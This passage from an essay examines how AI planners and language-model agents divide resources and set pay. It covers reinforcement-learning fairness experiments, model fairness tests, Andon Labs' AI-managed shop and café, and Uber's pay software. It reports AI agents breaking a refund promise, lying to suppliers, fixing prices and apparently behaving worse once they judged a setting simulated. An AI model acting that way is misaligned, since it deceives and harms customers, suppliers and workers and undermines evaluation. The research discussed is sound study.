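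Secrecy about pay has to be fairly complete, however. In the Indian workshops, unequal pay did the most damage when people knew each other's wages but couldn't judge each other's output. If Bram hears a rumour about Ada's higher wage and has never seen her dig, he will resent the gap without seeing any reason for it. The machine would then have to level their pay, show them the output figures or guard the secret better. It would pick whichever used the least zinc, though only levelling their pay would give Bram more to eat.

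An employer can also let somebody else make the unpopular decision. In an experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, *Shifting the Blame* (2012), a player could either choose between a fair and an unfair division or pass the choice to a second player who would also profit from the unfair one. The victims could then punish either player. When the second player chose the unfair division, the victims mostly punished that player rather than the one who had passed on the choice. Aaron Garvey and colleagues found in *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human* (2023) that customers take a disappointing offer better from an AI and a pleasing one better from a person. An AI employer, such as those set up by Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, could therefore announce wage cuts itself and hire a human foreman to hand out raises.

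None of these methods works if people can see the unfairness, and people sometimes mind it on others' behalf. For *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behaviour on Worker Productivity* (2020), Matthias Heinz and colleagues set up a call centre, hired people for two shifts, and dismissed some of them between the shifts. Those who stayed lost nothing and had no future with the firm to worry about, but their productivity fell by 12%, apparently because they thought the employer had treated their colleagues unfairly.

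This could be enough to get Cora some food. When the machine gives her nothing, Ada and Bram dig 39 kilos a day. If they were as upset as the call-centre workers, they would dig 12% less, or about 34 kilos. Moving one bowl from Ada to Cora would lower the total from 39 to 36, so the machine would gain by doing it if one bowl satisfied the miners. If it took two bowls to satisfy them, the total would fall to 33, and the machine would get more by giving Cora nothing and accepting their anger. Cora's ration would therefore depend on how much unfairness her neighbours would tolerate seeing, and the machine could avoid giving her even one bowl by moving her out of their sight.

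## Experiments in which artificial agents divide resources

So far the zinc machine has always found the division of food that brought in the most zinc. Real artificial agents have to learn which actions bring the most reward, and they sometimes learn badly. The agents most like an AI without a conscience start with no knowledge of people and learn only by reinforcement. Their designers choose the reward and can leave everyone else's welfare out of it.

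### Selfish learners in an orchard

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) put groups of five artificial agents into two simple video games, where an agent scores a point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and an agent that cleans the river has to leave the apples to the others. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are close by, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can also fine another, which means losing one point itself to take fifty from its target.

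Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves did badly at both games. In Cleanup, each agent did better by leaving the cleaning to others, but if nobody cleaned, no apples grew. In Harvest, they took too many apples too soon.

Hughes and colleagues then made some agents averse to inequality, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had devised to describe people. The agent's score becomes

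u = r − α × (others' average lead over it) − β × (its average lead over others),

where r is its own recent reward and a lead counts as zero if there isn't one. The number α measures something like envy, and β something like guilt.

Suppose one agent has ten apples and the other four have four each. For an agent with four apples and an α of 5, the others' average lead is 6/4, or 1.5, so its score is 4 − 7.5 = −3.5. If it fines the leader, it loses one point and the leader loses 50, leaving them at 3 and −40. The other three agents are now each one point ahead of it, so the average lead falls to 3/4, or 0.75, and its score rises to 3 − 3.75 = −0.75, whereas a selfish agent would only lose a point by imposing the fine.

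Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five guilty agents ended up doing most of the cleaning. It worked only when most of the group shared it, because selfish agents could take advantage of guilty ones. Envy worked best in Harvest, where a single envious agent could stop the others from overharvesting by fining them, though the fines wasted much of what the group gained.

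The selfish agents did poorly partly because they were bad at learning. An agent that overharvests gets its apples now and suffers for it much later, which makes it hard for reinforcement learning to connect the two. Inequality aversion penalised the agent immediately, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed that penalty, its benefit disappeared. The zinc machine would plan better than these agents. It would also get a share of everything the town produced, whereas an agent that cleaned the river left most of the extra apples to others. So the experiment gives little reason to expect that an AI without a conscience would ruin a resource it controlled.

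A simpler test in the same paper is more informative about distribution. Two agents sat in separate rooms, and one could press a button to send its remaining apples to the other. In another version, the button gave the poorer agent extra apples from an outside store, at no loss to the agent that pressed it. A selfish agent has no reason to press either button, and the selfish learners behaved accordingly. Similarly, the output-maximiser had no reason to give the four spare units of food to someone who couldn't work. Guilty agents pressed both buttons much more often. Envious agents used a third button that destroyed a richer agent's apples without benefiting themselves, so an aversion to inequality can also make an agent do harm.

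Later work found that selfish agents can learn to cooperate without guilt or envy. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2024) trained agents to take into account that the other players were also learning, so an agent's actions now would affect how they treated it later. These agents cooperated with one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a simplified version of Cleanup. They exploited a simpler learner that didn't take their learning into account, which suggests that they cooperated only when the other player could leave them worse off for defecting.

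### Rewarding a planner for equality

The agents in the orchard were all equals. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) put a planner above the simulated workers, a position closer to the zinc machine's. Four or ten workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. A skilled builder earned up to thirty coins for a house and an unskilled one as few as ten. Each worker learned by reinforcement to get coins without doing too much work. The planner also learned by reinforcement. It set income tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the workers. The planner could see what workers owned and earned, but not how skilled they were.

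Training the workers and the planner at the same time is difficult, because workers who face very high taxes early may learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers practise without taxes, then gradually introduced taxes at random rates before the planner began to improve them.

They gave the planner one of two goals. One was a sum of the workers' satisfaction that gave more weight to those with lower incomes. The other was total income multiplied by equality, which Zheng and colleagues measure as

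E = 1 − G × N/(N − 1),

where N is the number of workers and G is the Gini coefficient on a scale from 0 to 1. This goal is more egalitarian than it looks. For two workers with incomes a and b, E works out at 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), so

E × (a + b) = a + b − |a − b|,

which is twice the smaller income. Making the richer worker still richer earns the planner nothing. With four workers, the same calculation gives the poorest one's income a weight of 2, the next two 4/3 and 2/3, and the richest one's a weight of zero. The richest worker matters to such a planner only as someone who pays taxes and buys other people's wood.

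The planner scored 12% higher on this goal with four workers, and 8.6% higher with ten, than a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula sets tax rates according to how incomes vary and how strongly people respond to taxes. On the other goal, the gains were 8% with four workers and 2% with ten. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else, but in the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder led it to buy less wood and stone, so the poorest workers earned less even though they didn't pay that tax. The planner learned to tax middle incomes most heavily and to charge lower rates just above and below them. High earners in turn learned to reduce their tax by bunching their income into certain years.

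Neither goal rewarded output alone. Of all the tax systems that Zheng and colleagues compared, having no taxes always gave the highest output and the least equality, so a planner rewarded only for output would probably have learned to keep rates near zero and leave the poorest workers poor. This conclusion depends on the simulated workers never getting hungry, so a worker with no coins can work as fast as anyone else, unlike an underfed miner.

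The machine in the zinc town would feed Cora as well as anyone else if its designers changed only its reward, multiplying the kilos of zinc by E as in the planner's egalitarian goal. For three people, E is twice the smallest share plus the middle share, divided by the total. The division that brought in 39 kilos of zinc gave Ada nine bowls, Bram three and Cora none, so E is 3/12 and the score is 39 × 0.25 = 9.75. Giving each person four bowls brings in only 24 kilos, but E is 1, so the score is 24, the highest possible for any division into whole bowls.

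Researchers have since given the planner's job to language models. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes one that improved its tax rates by trying them on simulated workers and reading the results, without further training. In one test, its rates raised the chosen measure of welfare 93% above the level under American tax brackets. A conventional search that started from the model's answer raised it by 114%. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language model did better than Saez's formula, increasing equality without much loss of output. Both planners already had a goal that included people's welfare, so they pursued fairness well without having to choose it.

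*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax systems in the AI Economist depends on the measure of welfare, and may not hold if workers can respond in ways the simulation leaves out. In Zheng and colleagues' own results, for example, Saez's formula always beat the American rates on the weighted sum of satisfaction but often lost to them on equality multiplied by income. Real workers might also emigrate or hide their earnings, which the simulated workers can't do.

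### A planner that wants votes

A planner can also have a reason to redistribute if its reward depends on people who want it to. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system whose only reward was votes. Their game had four players. One started each round with ten coins, and the other three each started with the same amount, from two to ten coins. Everyone chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then determined each player's share.

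The table shows three possible rules. In its example, a rich player puts in five of ten coins and three poor players each put in both their coins. The fund then grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| How the rule shares the fund | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By number of coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By fraction of own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they put in, and contributions fell as people learned to rely on others. Sharing by number of coins encourages everyone to contribute but keeps the rich player far ahead. Sharing by fraction rewards poor players who give what they can, but the rich player in the table gets back only half of what they put in, and rich players did not raise their contributions the way poor players did.

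Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then had the system develop its own rule by trying out rules on these imitations. They tested that rule on new players who earned real money. People played one game under the system's rule and one under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The system's rule won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against sharing by number of coins and 55% against sharing by fraction. In the most unequal groups, it did no better than sharing by fraction.

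The system learned to pay people largely according to the fraction of their coins they put in, but to give almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but 63% of players preferred the system's rule to the referees' decisions. The referees hesitated to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave too little to poor players who had contributed most of what they had.

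Koster and colleagues trained a second system with the same reward but a less accurate model of how people behave, using simulated players who maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. In unequal groups, it paid the three poorer players and neglected the rich one, which looks like an easy way to win three votes out of four. But rich human players soon stopped contributing, which left even the poor players worse off, and 57% of people preferred the original system. When everyone started with the same amount, the two systems did about equally well.

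Neither system cared about fairness. They redistributed because every player had a vote, and in most groups three of the four players were poor. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. Their game also had nobody like Cora, because even the poorest player had two coins to contribute. A planner trained to win votes would have some reason to feed Cora if she could vote, but it might give up her vote if the others wanted her rice.

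### Equality as a by-product

A follow-up study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), removed the votes and rewarded a planner only for the total that four human players took home, however unequally they shared it. The planner is close to an output-maximiser, though the zinc machine would count what it got itself rather than what people kept.

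The planner controlled a pool of up to 200 units. In each round it gave some to the players, who kept what they liked and returned the rest, and the returned units grew by 40%. If the planner handed out a full pool, the players had to return about 143 units (200/1.4) to refill it, so they could keep about 57. That total was the same whether one player kept all 57 or four players kept about 14 each, so the planner had no reason to give units to every player unless doing so changed how the players behaved.

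When a fixed rule gave everyone equal amounts, people kept too much, and only 5% of games lasted the full forty rounds. When another rule gave each player an amount proportional to what they had just returned, 60% of games lasted that long, but none with all four players still taking part. Like villagers too hungry to work, players who returned nothing in one round could never recover, because they got nothing in the next and so had nothing to return.

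The trained planner avoided that trap. It stopped giving to players who kept too much, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to draw them back in. It was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. The players earned about 150% more than under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient of their earnings fell from almost 40 to a little over 20. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this kind of research, explains why a planner might make so much difference. A group that shares a resource can settle into a pattern where everyone cooperates or one where everyone takes too much, and either pattern can last.

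The planner counted only the total, yet it produced a good deal of equality. Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner. It rewarded people according to what they returned until the pool was nearly full, and then shared equally. In a new experiment, the simple rule produced about the same total as the planner, with smaller gaps between players. A planner that counts only the total has no reason to choose the more equal of two rules that produce the same total. After further training, a new version of the planner achieved a higher total than the simple rule, but with more inequality. Players said the simple rule was fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. That preference would affect the planner's choices only if dissatisfied players returned less.

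### What a language model gives away

Unlike these planners, language models learn from human writing, which includes published accounts of the games economists use to study fairness. In one of these, the *dictator game*, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who can't refuse. Many people give something, even though they could keep it all.

Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, ran such an experiment on four OpenAI models in December 2022. The resource was tokens, the units in which OpenAI sells the use of its models, and the researchers offered to buy them for the model being tested. They first checked whether each model would take as many tokens as it could when nobody else was involved. The most capable model, text-davinci-003, did so 92% of the time. The other three did so less than a fifth of the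 time, so their later choices are weak evidence of selfishness or generosity.

When text-davinci-003 could share its tokens, it typically gave 22% to the experimenter, 24% to a charity and between 32% and 36% to another AI model. Its gifts to the experimenter were distributed much like those of more than 20,000 people who had divided money with others in earlier experiments. Johnson and Obradovich compare its greater generosity to other models with the way people favour their own group.

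Although buying tokens gave the researchers a real stake, it's hard to see how it gave the model one. Nobody had trained it to seek more use, and a larger purchase wouldn't change how it worked. The selfish agents in the orchard had learned from every apple they gained or lost, whereas text-davinci-003 was only continuing a text about tokens, so it may have been reproducing what people usually do in such games.

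### Equal, envy-free or highest total

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked models to divide goods fairly among other people, and in most tests the models had no stake in the outcome. They used ten problems that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had earlier given to human volunteers, and ran each one 100 times on four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B.

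The researchers also give their own example of how ideas of fairness can conflict. Suppose Ada values a drill at 45, a lamp at 20 and a coat at 35, while Bram values them at 35, 40 and 25. The goods can't be split, but one can be left unused.

| Aim | Ada gets | Bram gets | Value to Ada | Value to Bram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | coat | drill | 35 | 35 |
| No envy | drill | lamp | 45 | 40 |
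| Best for the worse off | drill | lamp and coat | 45 | 65 |
| Highest total | drill and coat | lamp | 80 | 40 |

A division is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have what someone else got. The division with equal outcomes gives Ada the coat and Bram the drill, and it isn't envy-free because Ada would prefer the drill. Both people are better off if Ada gets the drill and Bram gets the lamp. That division is envy-free because each prefers their own item to the other's, but it leaves the coat unused. Giving the coat to Bram does the most for whoever is worse off, but Ada then envies him, because she values his lamp and coat at 55 and her own drill at only 45. Giving the coat to Ada instead produces the highest total value, 120, but leaves Bram with half as much as she has.

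The next table shows how often people and models gave each kind of answer in the ten original problems. Some columns add up to more than 100% because one answer can meet several standards.

| Answer | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As equal as possible | 31% | 9% | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Envy-free | 44% | 41% | 51% | 39% | 26% |
| Best for the worst off | 34% | 33% | 24% | 14% | 14% |
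| Highest total | 12% | 24% | 17% | 17% | 36% |

People gave the most equal answer about four times as often as the models did. These percentages measure preferences only roughly, because some kinds of answer were easier to find than others. One problem, for example, had 28 envy-free answers but only one perfectly equal answer.

The difference was clearer in a problem with three people, three goods and five units of money to divide. One division made everyone's share worth 45, for a total of 135. The highest possible total was 140, only 5 more, but reaching it meant giving two goods to one person and none to another. Of the human volunteers, 55% chose the equal division. GPT-4o produced it in 8% of runs, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never did.

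### Choosing from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna then listed four or five possible divisions for each of five problems and asked the models to pick the fairest. GPT-4o and Claude had hardly ever produced a perfectly equal division themselves, but GPT-4o now chose it more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude more than 70% in all but one.

The models' explanations suggest why. When they had to compose an answer, they usually went through the goods one at a time and gave each to somebody who valued it highly. This quickly produces a high total and sometimes avoids envy, but it seldom leads to equal outcomes, because giving someone a good that suits them may leave them better off than everyone else. To find the equal division, a model has to compare whole divisions and perhaps leave something unused. The models also made mistakes in arithmetic and misapplied their own definitions of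 fairness. Choosing from a menu removes most of these difficulties, so GPT-4o and Claude may have favoured equality but been unable to find the equal division themselves.

That explanation doesn't fit the other two models, Gemini and Llama, which picked the equal division less than 2% of the time even when it was on the list. In a further test where every option was unequal, GPT-4o chose the least unequal one in 89% of runs on one problem and 53% on another, whereas Gemini chose the most unequal one in 93% of runs on the first problem. Gemini and Llama seem to have favored a high total while calling it fairness.

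### Changing the instruction

The word "fair" greatly changed how all four models divided resources. When Hosseini and Khanna asked instead for the "most desirable" division, or for "an allocation", the models usually gave the one with the highest total. These models may therefore consider fairness only when asked to.

Telling models that they cared about the total worked better than telling them that they cared about equality. In the problem with the drill, the lamp and the coat, all four models found the highest total at least 96% of the time when the prompt said that they cared about it. When the prompt said that they cared about equality, GPT-4o found the equal division 26% of the time and the others less than 10%. John Horton had more success in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023). He told a version of GPT-3 that it cared only about fairness, only about the total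 or only about its own payoff, and it chose accordingly. But his model only had to pick one of two options, so the later models may have been worse at working out an equal division than at recognising one.

Changes unrelated to fairness also affected the models' answers. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for answers in a fixed format, Claude's most common answer changed in seven of the ten problems and GPT-4o's in three. Under that format, Gemini gave one particular answer to a problem 99 times out of 100, but only seven times after the researchers reordered the list of goods. When the prompt made the model one of the recipients, it sometimes favoured itself and sometimes gave up part of its share. Human volunteers answered much the same whether or not they would receive goods themselves.

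Newer models may have overcome some of these difficulties. Three goods and two people allow only 27 divisions, including those that leave something unused, and a model that can write a short program can check them all. But a model that can find the equal division won't necessarily choose it, and more reasoning may make a model less generous. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado (2025) gave models 100 points, which they could keep or put into a pool that would double and then be shared equally. GPT-4o put its points in 96% of the time, while OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, did so 20% of the time. Contributing in that game meant giving up the model's own points, so the results can't show how a reasoning model would divide food between Ada and Cora.

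All these tests of language models are also limited because the prompt supplies the motive as well as the problem. Horton's model looked selfish or fair depending on one sentence in its prompt. If a researcher told a model to get as much zinc as possible and it gave Cora nothing, it might only be following the instruction, as a kind person might when playing a ruthless character in a game. If the prompt asked for fairness and the model fed her, that wouldn't show that it would do so unasked. The researchers who trained planners by reinforcement learning at least knew what the reward was, because they had chosen it.

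## AI systems that already manage and pay people

Some AI systems now decide what real people earn. Their record is useful because tests with imaginary goods can't show what a model will do with real wages. One company has put language models in charge of small businesses and told them to make a profit, but the models often gave money away. Ride-hailing and delivery companies have for years used a different kind of software to set their workers' pay, and it seems to have served its owners well.

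### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs, which sets up AI-run businesses, aims to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company leased the premises for three years and gave Luna internet access and a company card with $100,000 to spend. It instructed Luna to set up a shop on the premises and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes.

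The same month, the company opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which handles everything from hiring staff to ordering supplies (Farrant, 2026, *Would you take orders from a chatbot?*). Mona runs on Google's Gemini and Luna on Anthropic's Claude, though accounts differ on the version of Claude. The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6, The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Opus 4.8, and a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows the shop's tablet labelled Fable 5.2 in December. Andon Labs may have changed models as new ones came out, so Luna's record probably reflects more than one model.

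Luna was an indulgent boss. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that it answered late arrivals with "no worries", gave days off even when that meant closing the shop, and offered to lend an employee money. A manager that cared only about profit would be unlikely to close the shop to give someone a day off unless it expected better work in return. One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had. Others disliked working for software despite the good terms, calling the experience "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

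Luna could also put the business first. It updated the staff handbook after security footage showed an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour, according to Success. It didn't always tell applicants they would be working for an AI, and it said that mentioning this in the advertisement would put off good candidates.

Success reports that Luna paid its female employees $2 an hour less than the man it hired, and SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) credits the *New York Times* with noticing the difference. The comparison covers only two women and one man, who may have had different experience or asked for different wages, so it can't show whether the model favoured men. But an employer can be generous to its staff as a whole and still divide the money unfairly. Unequal pay would also be an odd choice for a shop seeking profit, since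 the Indian workshops lost output when workers couldn't see a reason for it.

### The first dismissal

On August 14, 2026, Andon Labs reported that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believed this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. Luna's handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in thirty days and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. The Star reported that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, and that Luna kept forgiving the lateness for weeks. Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit.

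Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, recounts other problems besides the lateness. The employee asked to buy snacks on the company card and bought them even after Luna withdrew its permission. Another time, Luna replied "STOP" when the employee announced a trip to the store while nobody else was there to mind the shop.

Accounts conflict on whether Luna had warned the employee. The Next Web and Ynetnews both report months of escalating warnings and extra training. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that a member of Andon's staff told Luna that earlier warnings had been issued, and that Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, adds that Luna had recorded only six of the seventeen late arrivals. These accounts could all be true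 if Luna had complained about some of the lateness without sending the written warning its handbook required. Luna's first recommendation supports this reading, since a manager with a written warning on file would have had less reason to propose one.

In either case, the dismissal is poor evidence that Luna would sacrifice an employee for profit. People at Andon Labs raised the question, reminded Luna of the rules, reviewed its answer and carried out the decision. In April, *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post under Luna's name, described firing someone as serious because a livelihood was at stake. Luna's later reluctance was consistent with that view.

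Andon Labs also replayed the situation with other models. The most advanced ones made the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones hesitated more. Co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly. The replays are consistent with that, but the more advanced models may just have been better at detecting that the employee had missed the start of three shifts in four, for which many kind managers would also have dismissed them.

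### How much the leniency lost

The size of the shop's loss is uncertain. The Hustle, citing Inc. magazine, puts it at $62,000 after four months. Ynetnews reports that the balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, which would be a loss of $38,800. Because $62,000 is so close to $61,200, somebody may have mistaken the money left for the money lost. The tablet in KQED's December photograph shows an unexplained $26,247.21. If that is the shop's balance, it fits either account.

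Petersson blames the losses on lenient management and a lack of business intuition, but rent also explains much of them. At $7,500 a month, four months' rent comes to $30,000, almost half of the larger figure and more than three quarters of the smaller one. Luna also made poor purchases, ordering 1,000 toilet-seat covers and trying to sell most of them in the shop. Mona made similar mistakes in Stockholm. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to Andon Labs, which Willison quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). By mid-May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, had less than $5,000 left of its initial budget of just over $21,000. In The Star's *The barista is human* (2026), Petersson says that Mona forgets old orders once they no longer fit in the text it can consider at one time.

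Forgetting might also explain some of Luna's kindness, since Luna can't enforce a rule it has forgotten. Tolerating lateness can also make financial sense. Suppose each late arrival shuts the shop for half an hour, and the shop would otherwise earn $30 an hour after paying for its stock. Seventeen late arrivals would then cost the shop $255, which may be less than the cost of finding and training someone new, so a machine with λ at zero might also keep the employee. Neither explanation accounts for the offer of a loan.

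An earlier experiment gives clearer evidence. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, again for profit. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius didn't take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15. Employees also talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it gave staff a discount although almost all its customers were staff. Selling a cube for less than it cost can't raise profit unless it brings in other business, so bad memory and high rent don't matter here. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too ready to agree to customers' requests.

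For a second phase, the researchers gave Claudius better tools and an AI boss, Seymour Cash, that was supposed to keep it profitable. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss shared some of Claudius's softness and still approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The Next Web reports that the loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Much of that improvement came from better tools and stricter procedures.

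None of this generosity followed a recognisable standard of fairness. Anthropic's employees were not the worst-off people in San Francisco, and they got cheap cubes because they asked for them. An assistant with the same habits would probably give Ada a tenth bowl of rice if she asked nicely, and it might feed Cora too, but only if she could get there to ask.

### Simulated businesses that fixed prices

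Similar models have behaved much less kindly in simulations. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on running a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email and setting prices over many months. In a later version, the model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended that year with about $8,000 on average, up from about $5,500 for the previous best model, Gemini 3 Pro. Opus promised one customer a refund and then kept the money. It also lied to suppliers about what their rivals were charging. When it competed against three other agents, it persuaded all of them to charge the same prices, including $2.50 for standard items.

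Anthropic reported similar lying and price-fixing by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it released the same month. If The Next Web is right about the version, this model ran Andon Market.

A cartel like this needs patience. Suppose four sellers buy bottles of water for $1 each. When they compete, they charge $1.50, and each sells 100 bottles a week and makes $50. If they all charge $2.50, each sells 60 and makes $90. But a seller who secretly drops to $2.40 might sell 150 and make $210 that week, after which the others stop cooperating and everyone goes back to $50. With a weekly discount factor of δ, keeping to the agreement is better if

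90/(1 − δ) ≥ 210 + 50δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ 0.75.

Almost any business that plans beyond next month is that patient. Patience led Olson's bandit to leave farmers more of their harvest, because he would lose by ruining them. Here it helps sellers keep prices high together, so customers pay a dollar more per bottle and buy fewer bottles.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pairs of agents built on GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level without any open agreement or instruction to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how high the prices went, much as the wording of a request affected how models divided goods in Hosseini and Khanna's tests.

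The instruction may therefore explain part of the difference between Luna and the simulated sellers. "Do whatever it takes" encourages a model to abandon the ordinary decency that "make a profit" still allows. Andon Labs also noticed signs that Opus 4.6 had identified its setting as a simulation, where cheating a customer harms nobody. A model that behaves badly only when it classifies the victims as simulated would be less dangerous than the simulation suggests, but it could still harm real people if it misclassified them.

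The refund case counts against the idea that these models are generous to people who talk to them and hard on people who don't, because the customer had written in to ask for the refund.

### What Uber's software did to drivers' pay

Ride-hailing companies have much more experience of letting software decide pay. Until 2023, an Uber driver in Britain usually got the passenger's fare, which depended mainly on time and distance, minus a fixed commission. Uber then introduced *dynamic pricing*, under which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so the company's share can vary from trip to trip.

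*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by Reuben Binns and colleagues, compares Uber drivers' pay and working conditions before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing. Uber doesn't publish these records, so the researchers worked with drivers and a campaign group, Worker Info Exchange, to collect data on 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, which the drivers had obtained from Uber under data protection law. After the change, average pay fell from over £22 an hour to just over £19, adjusted for inflation but before the costs of fuel, insurance and the drivers' cars. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Drivers spent longer waiting for work, and their pay became less predictable and more unequal.

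The larger share explains only part of the fall in pay. A driver who used to keep 75% of each fare and now keeps 71% loses about one twentieth of their pay, which would bring £22 down to roughly £20.80. The remaining fall of more than £1.50 must have other causes, and longer waiting is an obvious one.

Uber replied that it didn't recognise the figures. It said it guarantees drivers at least the legal minimum wage, and that its British drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from the same period a year earlier. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer. The guarantee also applies only from when drivers accept a trip until it ends, so it doesn't cover the extra time they spend waiting.

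The study has weaknesses. It covers only some of Uber's roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain, and those who send their records to a campaign group may be unhappier with their pay than most. It also had no comparison group that kept the old system, so the researchers can't separate the software's effects from those of everything else that changed in 2023. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, a study of American cities by Jonathan Hall, John Horton and Daniel Knoepfle, two of whom had worked for Uber, found that drivers' hourly earnings rose at first when Uber raised fares. Within about two months, earnings returned to their starting level because drivers worked more and waited longer between passengers. Hourly pay in Britain could have fallen in a similar way if many new drivers joined.

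More drivers wouldn't by themselves raise Uber's percentage, but they would let the company raise it without running short of cars. Using American trip records, Len Sherman of Columbia Business School found a larger increase in Uber's share of the fare, from about 32% in 2022 to 42% by the end of 2024. Some of Uber's share there pays for insurance, so it isn't all profit. Still, both studies found that the company's share rose after its software could set pay and fares separately, which is what we would expect of software that serves its owner.

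### Paying each worker as little as they will take

Pricing each trip separately also makes it possible to set each person's pay separately. Suppose three passengers will each pay £20 for a trip, and three drivers are available. One will take a trip for £8, another wants at least £11, and the third wants at least £16.

| Pay offered | Trips | Company keeps | Drivers gain above their minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
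| £8 to everyone | 1 | £12 | £0 |
| £11 to everyone | 2 | £18 | £3 |
| £16 to everyone | 3 | £12 | £13 |
| Each driver's own minimum | 3 | £25 | £0 |

If the company has to pay every driver the same, it makes the most money by paying £11, and one passenger goes without a ride. If it knows each driver's minimum, all three passengers get a ride and the company makes £7 more, but each driver gets only that minimum. A machine that maximised the number of trips would rank the last two rows equally, although they differ by £13 for the drivers. Like the company that knows each driver's minimum, the zinc machine took everything the miners gained by working when it replaced a 50% tax with a fixed charge.

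Software doesn't need to ask drivers for their minimum, since it can estimate one from the offers they have accepted and refused. If a passenger pays F, and p(w) is the chance that a driver accepts an offer of w, the company's expected profit is

(F − w) × p(w).

For a trip with a £20 fare, a driver with some savings might accept £8 six times out of ten and £10 nine times out of ten. The company would make £7.20 on average by offering £8 and £9 by offering £10, so its software offers £10. Another driver, who has rent due on Friday, might accept £8 nine times out of ten and £10 nineteen times out of twenty. The company would then make £10.80 on average by offering £8 and only £9.50 by offering £10, so the software offers this driver £8 for the same trip. The calculation doesn't include rent or savings, but it still gives less to the driver who needs the money more, which is close to the reverse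 of giving priority to the worst off.

The difference depends on the drivers' bargaining power. If a rival app offered £11 for such trips, both drivers would turn down £10 much more often, and the software would have to raise its offers. Drivers could also force higher offers by refusing low ones together, if those with rent due could afford to join in.

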